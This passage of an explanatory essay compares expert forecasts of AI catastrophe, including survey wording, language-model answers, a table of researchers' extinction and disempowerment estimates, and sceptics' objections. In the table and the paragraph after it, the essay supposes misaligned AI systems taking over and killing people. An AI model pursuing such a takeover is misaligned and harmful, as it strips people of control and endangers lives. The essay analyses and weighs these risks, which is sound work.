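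The wording of a forecast matters just as much. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, with a financial loss of more than $100 billion counting as catastrophic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23 per cent of a panel to say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, and corrected it after a reader complained.

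Agreement between answers can mislead as well. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models also gave about 10 per cent when asked the AI Impacts question. Their answers don't add 241 independent opinions to the researchers' own, because the models were trained on much of the same text, which probably included news reports about the surveys.

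### Extinction and disempowerment are different forecasts

Several well-known researchers gave their own figures in 2026. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Veiga reports the estimate of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), a sceptical essay by a mathematician, mentions much higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports a statement from Paul Christiano that gives no number.

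| Who | Estimate | Of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Coxon | 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | No date given |
| Williams | 70%, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Extinction | Within three years |
| Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control | Very near term |
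| Carlsmith | 5%, later over 10% | Permanent disempowerment | By 2070 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Median 10% | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No date given |

Extinction is the narrower event, so it can't be more likely than the combined event in the last row. Two researchers could both answer 10 per cent to the AI Impacts question even if one was thinking almost entirely of extinction and the other of people living comfortably without any influence. If Christiano is right that misaligned AI systems would kill people in about half of takeovers, a 10 per cent chance of such a takeover means about a 5 per cent chance of deaths on that scale. benwr's step 3 requires only that people lose influence, while step 5 is about whether they survive, so the two steps need separate estimates.

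Other figures are even vaguer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include a terrible war from which people recovered.

### A possibility is not yet a probability

None of these numbers is a measurement. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past cases of people building superhuman agents to count. Hinton himself said that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk.

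It will also be hard to tell afterwards who was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070, another gives 40 per cent, and 2070 arrives safely. The first gave this outcome a 95 per cent chance and the second gave it 60 per cent, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the first by only about 61 to 39. If the catastrophe happened, there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts.

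Sceptics think that putting numbers on guesses makes them look more reliable than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that forecasts of AI extinction are based on neither past cases nor a tested theory, and are too unreliable to guide policy. On this view, Carlsmith has shown that a catastrophe is possible, but his percentages only describe how he feels about it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, went further and told the Wall Street Journal the same year that it was "complete B.S." to think AI would soon become an existential threat.

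The sceptics are right that a coherent story doesn't establish how likely the outcome is, but neither does a confident claim that the risk is close to zero. Carlsmith replies that people's actions often amount to bets about the future, even if they never state any odds. A government that lets companies connect very capable agents to everything is betting that the risk is small.

Some decisions need only a rough idea of the odds. A reader of Hanania's article replied that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for very similar policies, since both are far too high. Another reader added that someone may give a low estimate because they expect governments to step in. That person could agree with Williams about what would happen if governments didn't.
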